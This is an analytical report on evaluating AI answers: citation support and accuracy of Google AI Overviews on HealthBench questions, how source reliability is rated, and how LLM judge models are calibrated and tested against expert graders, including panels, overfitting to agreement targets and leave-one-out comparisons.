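In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured citation support, source quality and medical accuracy in the same set of answers. They studied AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries that Google shows above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and 3,474 of the overviews had enough text to grade. The overviews averaged 283 words, and those with citations averaged 8.5 sources. About 9% had no sources, and the share was higher for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

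The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point. They set aside the 20.8% that made factual claims without a citation, as well as headings, conversational text and statements with a cited page they couldn't retrieve. They checked the remaining 12,175 with HallOumi, an open model for comparing text with its sources, which classified 47.1% as supported by the cited pages. One unsupported statement advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave this advice.

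HallOumi was too strict, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected the figure. Two people checked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had passed 76.1% of those they judged supported and 9.1% of those they judged unsupported. If the true share of supported statements is $s$, HallOumi should pass

$$0.761\,s + 0.091\,(1 - s) = 0.471$$

Solving for $s$ gives about 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

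To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against 41,180 criteria written by HealthBench's physicians. GPT-4.1 agrees with these physicians about as well as they agree with one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, 21.6% for completeness and 38.2% overall. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. The completeness score is low partly because the physicians wrote the criteria for somewhat longer answers.

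But the overviews also contained dangerous mistakes. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did better on emergencies. On the 413 relevant questions, 94.9% of them included advice to seek care with appropriate urgency.

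The share of an overview's statements that were supported by its citations was almost uncorrelated with its combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation .01). Overviews without any citations had a combined score of 40.4% and those with citations 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of the cited pages was also only weakly correlated with the combined score. The correlation was −.05 for a set of criteria covering authorship, references, dates and disclosure of interests, and .10 for another covering medical authority and advice to consult a clinician.

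Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training and find citations afterwards, or that the cited pages may be out of date. The measurements could also have missed a real connection between citation support and accuracy. Most of the lost points were for omissions, which checking the existing statements can't detect. Each overview with citations also had only about four checkable statements, so a few errors by HallOumi could greatly change its support rate. Even so, citation support is a poor substitute for a test of medical accuracy.

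An answer to the warfarin question can be wrong even if its citation supports it. For example, it might say the mother needs no extra blood tests and link to an outdated page with the same advice. Another answer might correctly warn of bleeding but link to a page about warfarin and diet. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, therefore require two verdicts. The judge model uses only the cited page to decide whether the citation supports the claim, but may use all the evidence it has to decide whether the claim is true. A page that won't load doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

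AI Overviews seem to do much better on everyday searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches in March and April 2026 and found 11.0% unsupported. Social media pages that the researchers didn't download may have supported some of those claims, so the rate could be as low as about 5.3%.

Their searches were simpler than the medical questions, and their test was also easier. Their judge model could find support for a statement on any page the overview cited, while HallOumi had to find it on a page attached to that statement. An overview with misplaced links could therefore pass their test and fail HallOumi's. The harder test matters more to a reader who clicks on a link to check one sentence.

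### Who decides whether a source is reliable

The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI Overviews use better sources than ordinary Google search. Agnoli and colleagues found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six measures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found them more credible, averaging .732 against .611 on a scale from 0 to 1. The disagreement comes partly from which search results each study used for comparison. Agnoli and colleagues' medical study used the first five, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the whole first page, half of which was links to social media and similar sites. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also used only the first five, the overviews' advantage disappeared (.734 against .740).

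The studies also judged reliability differently. Agnoli and colleagues used a program that checked each page for signs such as a named medical author or a date. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a fixed list that rates 11,520 websites by combining several sets of expert and public ratings. When they tried three other rating systems, the overviews still scored higher on two, and the third showed no significant difference.

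NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, produces one of the best-known lists. Its experts give each outlet up to 100 points for qualities such as transparency, journalistic standards and correcting errors (*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, 2025). Fixed lists suit benchmarks because a site gets the same rating whichever chatbot cites it, and checking a list takes almost no effort. If the raters publish their criteria, an outlet or AI company can dispute a rating.

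Lists leave out many sources. NewsGuard ratings covered only 16% of the Bluesky posts with links in that study. The list that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used covered 60.4% of the overviews' sources, and most of the missing ones were social platforms or organisations' own sites, such as the National Football League's. In a test about the ceasefire, the monitors' own report might be the best source available but have no rating. New sites are also a problem, because people can create AI-generated ones faster than experts can rate them. *Synthetic Sources?* estimates that about 16% of the sources in its audit were AI-generated.

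A list also rates the publisher, but scoring a citation requires judging whether a particular page is good evidence for a particular claim. A state news agency is a weak source on who broke a ceasefire but a good one on what its government announced. NewsBench reports figures on state-controlled and commercial sources, so someone had to decide which outlets belong in those categories and when citing them is a fault.

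Judge models could rate sites that the lists leave out, but they are also biased. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared the models' ratings with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rejected 33% of the reliable ones. All three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones, so a benchmark that used such a judge would unfairly penalise some answers for citing good conservative journalism.

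These models are now old, and they were given neither NewsGuard's criteria nor the outlets' correction records. The comparison also treats NewsGuard's ratings as correct, so it can't show whether NewsGuard is biased. Still, other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to these three models. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Yang and Menczer in which ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets had a correlation of only .54 with experts' ratings.

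Asking members of the public to rate sources instead may not help much. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators without special training marked about 95% of mainstream news sources as trustworthy. The researchers thought this was too generous and probably reflected how well known the outlets were.

Another option is to have experts write criteria for judging individual pages. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, and the standing of its author, owner and website. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and a judge model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the quality. The largest error was on freshness, which is very important in news. The researchers also used those 45 pages to choose the judge's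 examples, so the judge may be less accurate on new pages. When they compared 12 AI models and search tools, GPT-5 came first and a search tool from Gensee, a company one of the researchers belongs to, came third.

For news, a grader could also look at the people and documents that a story relies on. The Santa Clara University benchmark tests whether models can identify them, using 43 articles in which trained students labelled the sources. Vincent and colleagues collected 645 annotations, each with up to five parts: the sourced statement, the type of source, its name, its title, and the reporter's explanation of why the source belongs in the story. In an article about a Florida law affecting transgender people, for example, the explanation for quoting an advocate was a passage about the advocate's difficulties with a driver's licence.

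*Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2026) tested how well 13 models identify the sourcing in news stories. The models were good at identifying a source's type, name and title, with scores of roughly 80% or more. Listing all the sourced statements was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at this with 83.66%, and GPT-5 scored 73.72%. The highest score for identifying why a source was in the story was 56.17%, by Claude 4 Sonnet.

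A grader often needs that last part to tell an eyewitness to the shelling from someone who heard about it later. It is also the hardest part to label, because the explanation can appear anywhere in the article and Vincent and colleagues had to define the category themselves. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Until someone tests those, a benchmark designer could have a judge model list the named sources in a story and then have a journalist decide which of them were in a position to know.

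## How a judge model is trained to apply expert criteria

Benchmark designers "train" or "calibrate" a judge model to try to make it give the verdicts that the experts would have given. This can involve anything from pasting a rubric into a chatbot's instructions to changing the billions of numbers inside the model. The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What experts supply | What changes |
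|---|---|---|
| Give a general model the rubric | The rubric | The instructions |
| Add graded examples | The rubric and some graded answers, ideally with reasons | The instructions, which become longer |
| Revise the instructions | Graded answers to compare with the judge's verdicts | The wording of the instructions |
| Fine-tune the model | Often thousands of verdicts | The numbers inside the model |
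| Train the model with rewards | Often thousands of verdicts | The numbers inside the model |

With every method, experts also have to grade some answers that the designers set aside for a final check.

### Giving a general model the rubric

In the simplest method, a designer puts the question, the answer, the rubric and the required verdict format into one prompt. The judge needs no expert labels (experts' verdicts on particular answers). In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with difficult pairs of answers, human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of four judge models by 25 to 46 percentage points compared with no rubric.

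More elaborate instructions don't necessarily work better. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing a judge. They used four sets of material that people had already scored:

- 235 school essays, with scores from 1 to 6.
- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests. Three people each marked whether the chatbot had complied.
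- 48 answers about biology. Three biologists with doctorates graded them against lists of up to 22 items.
- Records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. A biologist scored each one from 0 to 6.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1, one of five judge models in the study. Each figure is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. The last row instead shows weaker judge models given the plain rubric.

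| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric as written | .134 | .098 | .120 | .038 |
| Rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail | .131 | .436 | .129 | .133 |
| Separate check of each listed item | – | – | .144 | .086 |
| Rubric that a model has split into weighted criteria | .136 | .235 | – | – |
| Instructions that a program has optimised | .202 | .469 | .122 | .188 |
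| Weaker judge with the rubric as written | .286 | .346 | – | .129 |

The plain rubric was best, or within .003 of the best, on all four sets. The rewritten rubric did badly on harmful requests, where four of the five judge models had errors of .436 or .437. Perhaps the new wording led those four to give nearly every reply the same score.

Stronger judge models had 9 to 25 percentage points less error than weaker ones using the same plain rubric. RAND presents this as its main finding and credits the rubric, but the comparison measures the benefit of a better model. Dev and colleagues also had three administrative assistants grade essays and three research assistants grade biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was about 3 points lower than the assistants' on essays and not significantly different on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. None of the assistants was an expert, so the comparison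 can't show whether GPT-4.1 could replace an expert.

All five judge models are now old, and stronger ones may follow complicated instructions better. Weaker ones may need simpler tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from .263 to .155 when it checked one item at a time, but GPT-4.1 did not improve. A designer who wants to save money by using a small judge model should therefore test both approaches.

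### Adding answers that experts have graded

A rubric often leaves it unclear how strict a judge should be. The warfarin rubric requires an answer to advise "asking the doctor or pharmacist before the first dose". One judge might accept "check with your pharmacist soon" and another might not. An expert can settle this with a graded example that marks the criterion as not met because the mother could take the first tablet that evening, before asking.

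*Xpertbench* uses this method under the name ShotJudge, in four steps:

1. GPT-5 answers each task.
2. Experts, who don't know which model wrote the answer, mark every criterion as met or not met and write down their reasons.
3. Senior experts check these verdicts and reasons.
4. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric and the graded GPT-5 answer, and then grades another model's answer to the same task.

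The experts did this for 245 tasks with an average of about 17 criteria each, giving roughly 4,000 verdicts with reasons. The judge's rate of agreement with the experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement. If every case counted as one or the other, the judge agreed 76% of the time. *Xpertbench* reports that the judge did significantly better than it did without an example, but gives no figure for the comparison.

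A single example also can't cover every kind of answer. If GPT-5's answer gave the correct dose, the experts' reasons won't show the judge how to grade an answer with a wrong one. Two graded answers per task, one good and one poor, would probably teach the judge more but would double the experts' work.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a smaller study, does give before-and-after figures. The researchers put 20 of their 30 graded answers into the judge's instructions as examples and tested the judge on the other 10. Agreement with the human grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from .80 to .86. With only 10 test answers, a few changed verdicts could account for the whole gain.

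### Revising the instructions

Designers can also compare the judge's verdicts with the experts', work out why they differ and rewrite the instructions. For example, in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of AI systems that help run group discussions, the judge had to choose the better of two ways to step into a conversation. When the researchers studied where it agreed and disagreed with human graders, they realised that people assessed how the conversation was going before they judged the proposed step. The rubric had left out that first stage, so the researchers added it.

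News experts may have similar habits they don't think to mention. A journalist grading an answer about who broke a ceasefire might first decide whether that is still disputed, and only then consider whether the answer needs both sides' accounts. A judge model that skips the first step would penalize answers for omitting one side's account even on questions that investigators have already settled.

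Software can search for better wording of a judge's instructions. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a program that rewrites them one block at a time and measures how closely the judge's new scores match the order of human ratings. The improved rubric included a "default high" rule, which may have corrected for judges that were too harsh. But another common search method, which generates several complete rewrites and keeps the best, produced worse instructions than the handwritten ones.

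The optimised instructions in RAND's test also did poorly, but the program that optimised them had used no real expert labels. To save the scarce human grades, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write artificial answers meant to deserve particular scores, and kept only those that a second model scored the same way. They suspect that the optimised instructions fitted these artificial answers too closely. The result is a reason to be wary of artificial labels, but only weak evidence against optimising with real ones.

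Designers seem to need experts' verdicts to train a judge model to apply expert criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a cheaper procedure in which an editor model rewrote whichever parts of a rubric caused the most disagreement among five judge models. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by .069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' preset standard. Clearer wording can lead judges to interpret a criterion the same way without leading them to interpret it as experts do.

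### Fine-tuning on expert labels

In fine-tuning, a developer shows the model thousands of graded examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it becomes more likely to give the experts' verdicts. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) explores a method that takes less computation and leaves the weights unchanged. Instead, a program adjusts a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that it feeds to the model along with the ordinary instructions.

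*ClinConsensus*, Alibaba's benchmark of Chinese medical cases, provides a large test of full fine-tuning. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases, using 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Each group made 82,500 decisions, which the researchers could match one to one with the other group's. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of whom were residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45, all more senior than residents.

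The two groups' agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged .772 and ranged from .706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to .837 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Low agreement often arose when an answer gave sound general advice but the criterion required something specific. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Physicians disagreed about whether a plausible overview of possible causes satisfied criteria about when to seek emergency care.

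The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 52,209 physician verdicts on answers by 12 other models, and used another 5,933 to monitor the training. The table shows how closely three judges then matched each group on the 82,500 decisions, measured by macro-F1.

| Judge | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with instructions | .779 | .738 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | .782 | .771 |
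| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | .844 | .808 |

Fine-tuning raised macro-F1 by .062 and .037, and the small model's verdicts were closer to the physicians' than those of the much larger GPT-5.1. But the 12 chatbots whose answers were used for training had apparently answered the same 250 cases as the 11 used for testing. If so, the judge had already learned from physicians' verdicts on the same criteria. The test then shows that it can grade answers from new chatbots, but not whether it can grade answers to new questions. A benchmark of news answers needs a judge that can do both, because its questions keep changing.

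The *ClinConsensus* team still uses GPT-5.1 as its main judge, partly because GPT-5.1 has not been trained on the benchmark's own labels. GPT-5.1 is stricter than the physicians, however. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This matters more than usual because of how the benchmark calculates its score. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria scores zero, and one that meets $s$ criteria, where $s$ is at least 10, scores

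$$\frac{s - 9}{21}$$

The researchers set the threshold at 10 criteria because physicians' answers to 285 cases met an average of 10.2. Other physicians graded those answers, but GPT-5.1 grades the chatbots' answers. If physicians would credit a chatbot's answer with 13 criteria, it would score 19%. A judge that accepts about 30% fewer criteria would credit the same answer with only 9, and it would score zero. The threshold therefore makes chatbots look worse compared with physicians than they would if the same graders had assessed both.

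Fine-tuned judges also become outdated as general models improve. Prometheus, a family of open models fine-tuned to grade with rubrics, performed about as well as GPT-4, according to its developers. But in RAND's test, an early version had an error of .346 on harmful requests, compared with .098 for GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older model on which Prometheus was built. A team that fine-tunes a judge will probably have to repeat the work, so it makes sense to keep the expert labels in a form that can train the next model.

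### Training with rewards

A developer can also have the judge model write out its reasoning and a verdict, and automatically reward it when the verdict matches the expert's. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to matching verdicts. This saves the experts time because they don't have to write reasons. However, a matching verdict earns the reward even if the judge reached it for a bad reason, such as the answer's length.

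In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested preference training, a related method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Three open models rated health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers measured the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings on questions not used in training. The figures are averages for the three models.

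| Stage | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| No training | .081 |
| Human-rated examples in the instructions | .122 |
| Fine-tuning | .129 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | .132 |

Fine-tuning added little to the effect of putting human-rated examples in the models' instructions, and preference training added almost nothing to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models' ratings varied less than a third as much as people's. Afterwards they varied slightly more. The models had learned to use the whole scale but still ranked the answers poorly. One model did better, with a correlation of .184, when it had both training and the examples.

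These results are much worse than those of *ClinConsensus*, and the criteria may explain part of the difference. A judge rating "completeness" has to decide how complete an answer is, while a yes-or-no criterion tells it which fact to look for. On a second set of questions, Mukherjee and colleagues had five untrained judge models rate answers in eight Indian languages. The correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people when they rated whether an answer satisfied checkable requirements of the task, but only 58% as high when they rated whether the language sounded acceptable. Designers may gain more by having experts write narrower criteria than by training the judge more on broad ones.

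### Forum AI's procedure

Forum AI combines several of these methods for political questions, where narrow criteria are hard to write. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford who advises the company, introduced the approach in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. A later post by Forum AI describes the stages:

1. The company gathers political questions from a variety of online sources, to cover the subjects and kinds of question that people bring to chatbots.
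2. Staff hold long interviews with the experts about what a good answer contains and how they would examine one. The subjects include evidence, neutrality, the range of sources and whether the answer sounds more certain than it should.
3. Staff turn the interviews into a structured set of criteria.
4. The experts try out the criteria on real chatbot answers. Staff watch for ambiguous criteria and measure how far the experts agree, then revise the criteria and repeat the exercise.
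5. The company calibrates its judge models on the experts' verdicts and on the reasoning behind them. It compares the judges with the experts and makes changes until the two correlate strongly.
6. The hardest cases go to prominent experts and the company's leadership.

The fourth stage is a strength because experts often discover what they mean by a criterion only when they apply it. Including their reasoning is also sensible. For example, an expert might fail an answer about the ceasefire because it relies on one government's account. From the verdict alone, a judge model might learn to fail short answers or answers with few links, but the expert's explanation gives the actual reason.

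Forum AI believes its judge system is the first to be "deeply informed by the expert's own intellectual process" rather than by verdicts alone. ShotJudge also supplies experts' reasons, so the idea is not unique to Forum AI. Experts may leave out part of their reasoning, as the graders of group discussions did, and an interview could miss the same steps.

The posts omit most of the details an outsider would need to evaluate the procedure. They don't name the underlying model or say how many answers the experts graded, how closely they agreed, or what share of cases needed escalation. "Calibrated" could mean that the company rewrote the instructions, added examples or fine-tuned the model. The NewsBench announcement says that the calibrated judges "massively outperform basic LLMs" but gives no figures for the basic models. It refers readers to a white paper for the full methodology.

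### Why the final check needs untouched labels

According to the same announcement, Forum AI calibrated its judges by "iterating until the judges reached 86% agreement" with the experts' consensus. Stopping at a target can make a judge look better than it is if the team measures each new version against the same expert labels.

Luck is one reason. Suppose a judge would agree with experts on 80% of all possible answers, and a team tests it on 100. Any one version of the instructions has about an 8% chance of reaching 86% on those answers. Now suppose the team tries 20 versions, none of which is really any better. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 86% would be

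$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{20} \approx 0.81$$

The team would probably stop at that version and report 86%, although its agreement on new answers would still be 80%. In practice, all the versions grade the same answers, so their results would not be independent, and the chance of one reaching 86% by luck would be lower. That chance would also be far lower with 1,000 answers, because a judge with 80% agreement would almost never score that high.

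The second reason is that revisions can fit the particular answers in the sample, and a larger sample doesn't remove this problem. If the judge wrongly passes an answer that quotes only one ministry, the team might add a rule about ministries. The rule corrects the grade for that answer and raises the measured agreement, but the judge may still wrongly pass an answer that quotes only one army.

A team developing a judge model should divide the expert labels into three parts before it starts. It uses the first to write examples or fine-tune the judge, the second to choose between versions, and the third only once, to test the finished judge. If the team revises the judge after seeing the test result, it needs new labels for the next test. It should also keep all the answers to a given question in the same part. Otherwise the final test may include questions already used to develop the judge,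 as seems to have happened in *ClinConsensus*.

Researchers who separate the labels used as examples from those used for testing can still combine them when they report results. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, the judge's average error on completeness shrank from −.12 to −.08 as its half-point disagreements with people fell from seven to five. Seven half-points total 3.5 points, which gives an average of about .12 only when divided by all 30 answers. The reported averages therefore seem to include the 20 answers that the judge had already received, with their grades, as examples.

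Forum AI doesn't mention in its posts whether it kept any labels out of the tuning. The 86% may still be accurate, especially if the experts graded thousands of answers, but readers can't tell how much of it comes from repeated tuning. The same problem could affect the experts' agreement with one another, because the company revises the criteria until their verdicts are consistent. A fair check would have experts who didn't help write the criteria apply the finished version to answers that hadn't been used before.

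### Panels of judges

A designer can use several judges and take a majority vote instead of improving one judge. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. As with the law professors' grades, the gain depends on independence. If all nine judges make the same mistakes, the panel is still right 80% of the time.

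In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent judge models are, using a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Kohli gave the panel four tests of 1,000 items each. In three of them, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The fourth used pairs of chatbot answers for which the better one was already known. Kohli estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had made their usual kinds of error independently, allowing for some items being harder than others.

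| Task | Panel | Panel if errors were independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with different texts | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is more likely | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On the first three tasks, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent voting would have achieved. The best single judge matched it on one task and beat it on the other three. Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

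$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of .391, as on the first task, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judge models from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair. Giving the more accurate judges more weight didn't help much either, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

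Kohli did not test rubric grading, where judges may share fewer errors. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. However, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. The comparison with the best single judge favours that judge, because a designer needs expert labels to identify it. Kohli notes earlier research in which panels beat the average judge, so a panel may be a reasonable choice for a designer who has few labels and might otherwise pick a poor judge.

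Agreement among the judge models on a panel is not evidence that the panel agrees with experts. When Mukherjee and colleagues had judge models and people rate whether answers used acceptable language, the average correlation was .356 between two judges, .357 between two people, and .207 between a judge and a person. The judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but they applied a different standard, and averaging more judges brought the result closer to that standard than to the people's.

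A panel can still help designers decide which verdicts experts should check. On Kohli's first task, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so having experts check only the split verdicts would still leave them about two-thirds of the work. They would also need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since about one in eleven was wrong.

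## How a judge model is tested against experts

A judge model can agree with experts on single criteria, on the grade of a whole answer, or on which system is best. High agreement at one level doesn't guarantee high agreement at another. The measured agreement also depends on whether the testers compared the judge with one expert, with any of several, or with the majority.

### Criteria, answers and rankings

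A judge's errors on individual criteria can cancel out in an answer's score. The first warfarin reply earned 11 of 14 points. Suppose the judge had wrongly denied the reply credit for advising the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist (4 points) and wrongly credited it with recommending a clotting test (3 points). Two of the judge's four verdicts would have been wrong, but the score would have been 10 instead of 11.

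All-or-nothing scoring can also hide a judge's errors on individual criteria. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer to a legal research question as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations check out. To test the judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers had it and three attorneys grade 45 answers against a total of 341 criteria. The judge agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria. If its errors had been independent, it would have matched the majority on every criterion in only about 36% of the answers. But it agreed with the majority on whether the whole answer passed in 86.7% of cases. The overall verdicts can match despite errors on individual criteria because an answer that misses three criteria fails even if the judge marks only one of them as missed.

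Rankings of systems are often easier to get right. A judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't change their order, and averaging over many answers removes much of the random error. Nagl lists a study of German court press releases in which a judge's ranking of ten systems correlated at .94 with the experts' ranking.

A judge model may rank systems in much the same order as experts only because the systems differ widely in quality. Drozdov and colleagues ranked 13 models, and only two of the 12 differences between neighbouring models were statistically significant. A second group of attorneys could easily rank the models in the other ten pairs differently.

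### Why a majority is easier to match

Testers often measure how well the judge agrees with the majority of experts, then compare this with how well the experts agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a majority usually makes fewer errors than a single expert.

A judge model can agree with the experts' majority verdict more often than two experts agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three experts and a judge each reach the right verdict on a criterion 85% of the time, and their errors are all independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in .85² + .15², or about 75%, of cases. The experts' majority is right about 94% of the time, so the judge agrees with it in .85 × .94 + .15 × .06, or about 81%, of cases. This is 6 points higher than the agreement between two experts.

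*Legal Research Bench* compares its judge's agreement with the majority of attorneys, 87.4% (a kappa of .715), with a figure of 83.4% (.644) for the attorneys themselves. The paper's table of results defines the second figure as agreement between one attorney and another, so, as Nagl points out, the two are not directly comparable. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 75% of the criteria, and the average attorney sided with the majority on about 92%. The 92% figure overstates the attorneys' agreement, however, because each attorney's own vote helps to form the majority.

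The choice of reference matters most when experts disagree a lot. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. If a match with any expert counts as a success, disagreement among the experts makes the judge look better.

### Leaving one expert out

A fairer method compares the judge and a human expert with the same group of experts. Testers set one expert aside, measure how often that expert and the judge each agree with the remaining experts, and repeat this for every expert.

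*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, shows how much this can change the result. Four experts graded 190 items, and the researchers compared their grades with the judge's in three ways.

| Comparison (kappa) | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge against the majority, experts against one another | .54 | .43 |
| Both against individual experts | .40 | .43 |
| Both against the majority of the other three experts | .46 | .52 |

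The judge is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. The first row leaves out 26 items on which the experts split two against two, and these are probably among the hardest to grade. A vote among three can't tie, so the last row avoids this problem.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this method into a pass-or-fail test. It needs at least three experts and 50 to 100 answers, and works as follows:

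1. Set expert A aside. For each answer, work out what share of the other experts agree with the judge and what share agree with A.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's figure, because experts cost more than a judge model. Then test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what is left.
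4. Repeat this for every expert, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

In symbols, the judge wins against an expert if the data show convincingly that

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{expert}} - \varepsilon$$

where each $\rho$ is a share from step 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance. Suppose the judge does at least as well as A on 85 of 100 answers, A does at least as well as the judge on 90, and the allowance is .10. The judge's .85 is higher than .90 − .10, but with 100 answers the lead could easily be luck. With the same shares on 400 answers, the judge would win against A, at least before the correction in step 4.

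In this example, the judge can win even though A matched the other experts slightly better. Passing therefore shows that the judge is good enough to justify the saving, but not that it is as accurate as an expert. Anyone using the test for answers about drug interactions needs to justify this allowance.

The test is also easier to pass when the experts disagree, because each expert's verdicts then predict the others' poorly. Nagl lists LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, whose judge passed against three experts who agreed with one another at only .49 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

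The test suits small panels whose members each grade many answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts, too few to test the judge against any individual rater. The researchers instead reported how often the judge did at least as well as the rater left out, averaged over all raters.

### Physicians and judges on HealthBench

Later studies have checked their own judge models against the physicians' verdicts on HealthBench's 29,511 cases. The usual scoring method compares the judge's verdict with each physician's, and each physician's verdict with those of the others who graded the same case.

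| Judge | Cases | Judge's macro-F1 | Physicians' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tested by Agnoli and colleagues | Random sample of 3,000 | .707 | .681 |
| Gemma-4-31B, tested in *MeditronFO* | All 29,511 | .698 | .672 |

Both judges scored .026 higher than the physicians. The physicians' score was also higher on the smaller sample, so the difference between the judges' scores of .707 and .698 doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the better judge.

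However, these verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench scores also depend on criteria that physicians wrote for a single question, such as a penalty for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues used many of these question-specific criteria to grade Google's overviews, so the physician comparison supports only part of the judge's grading.

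*MeditronFO* compared two judges' scores for answers by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and the Consensus score uses only the general criteria.

| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
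| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

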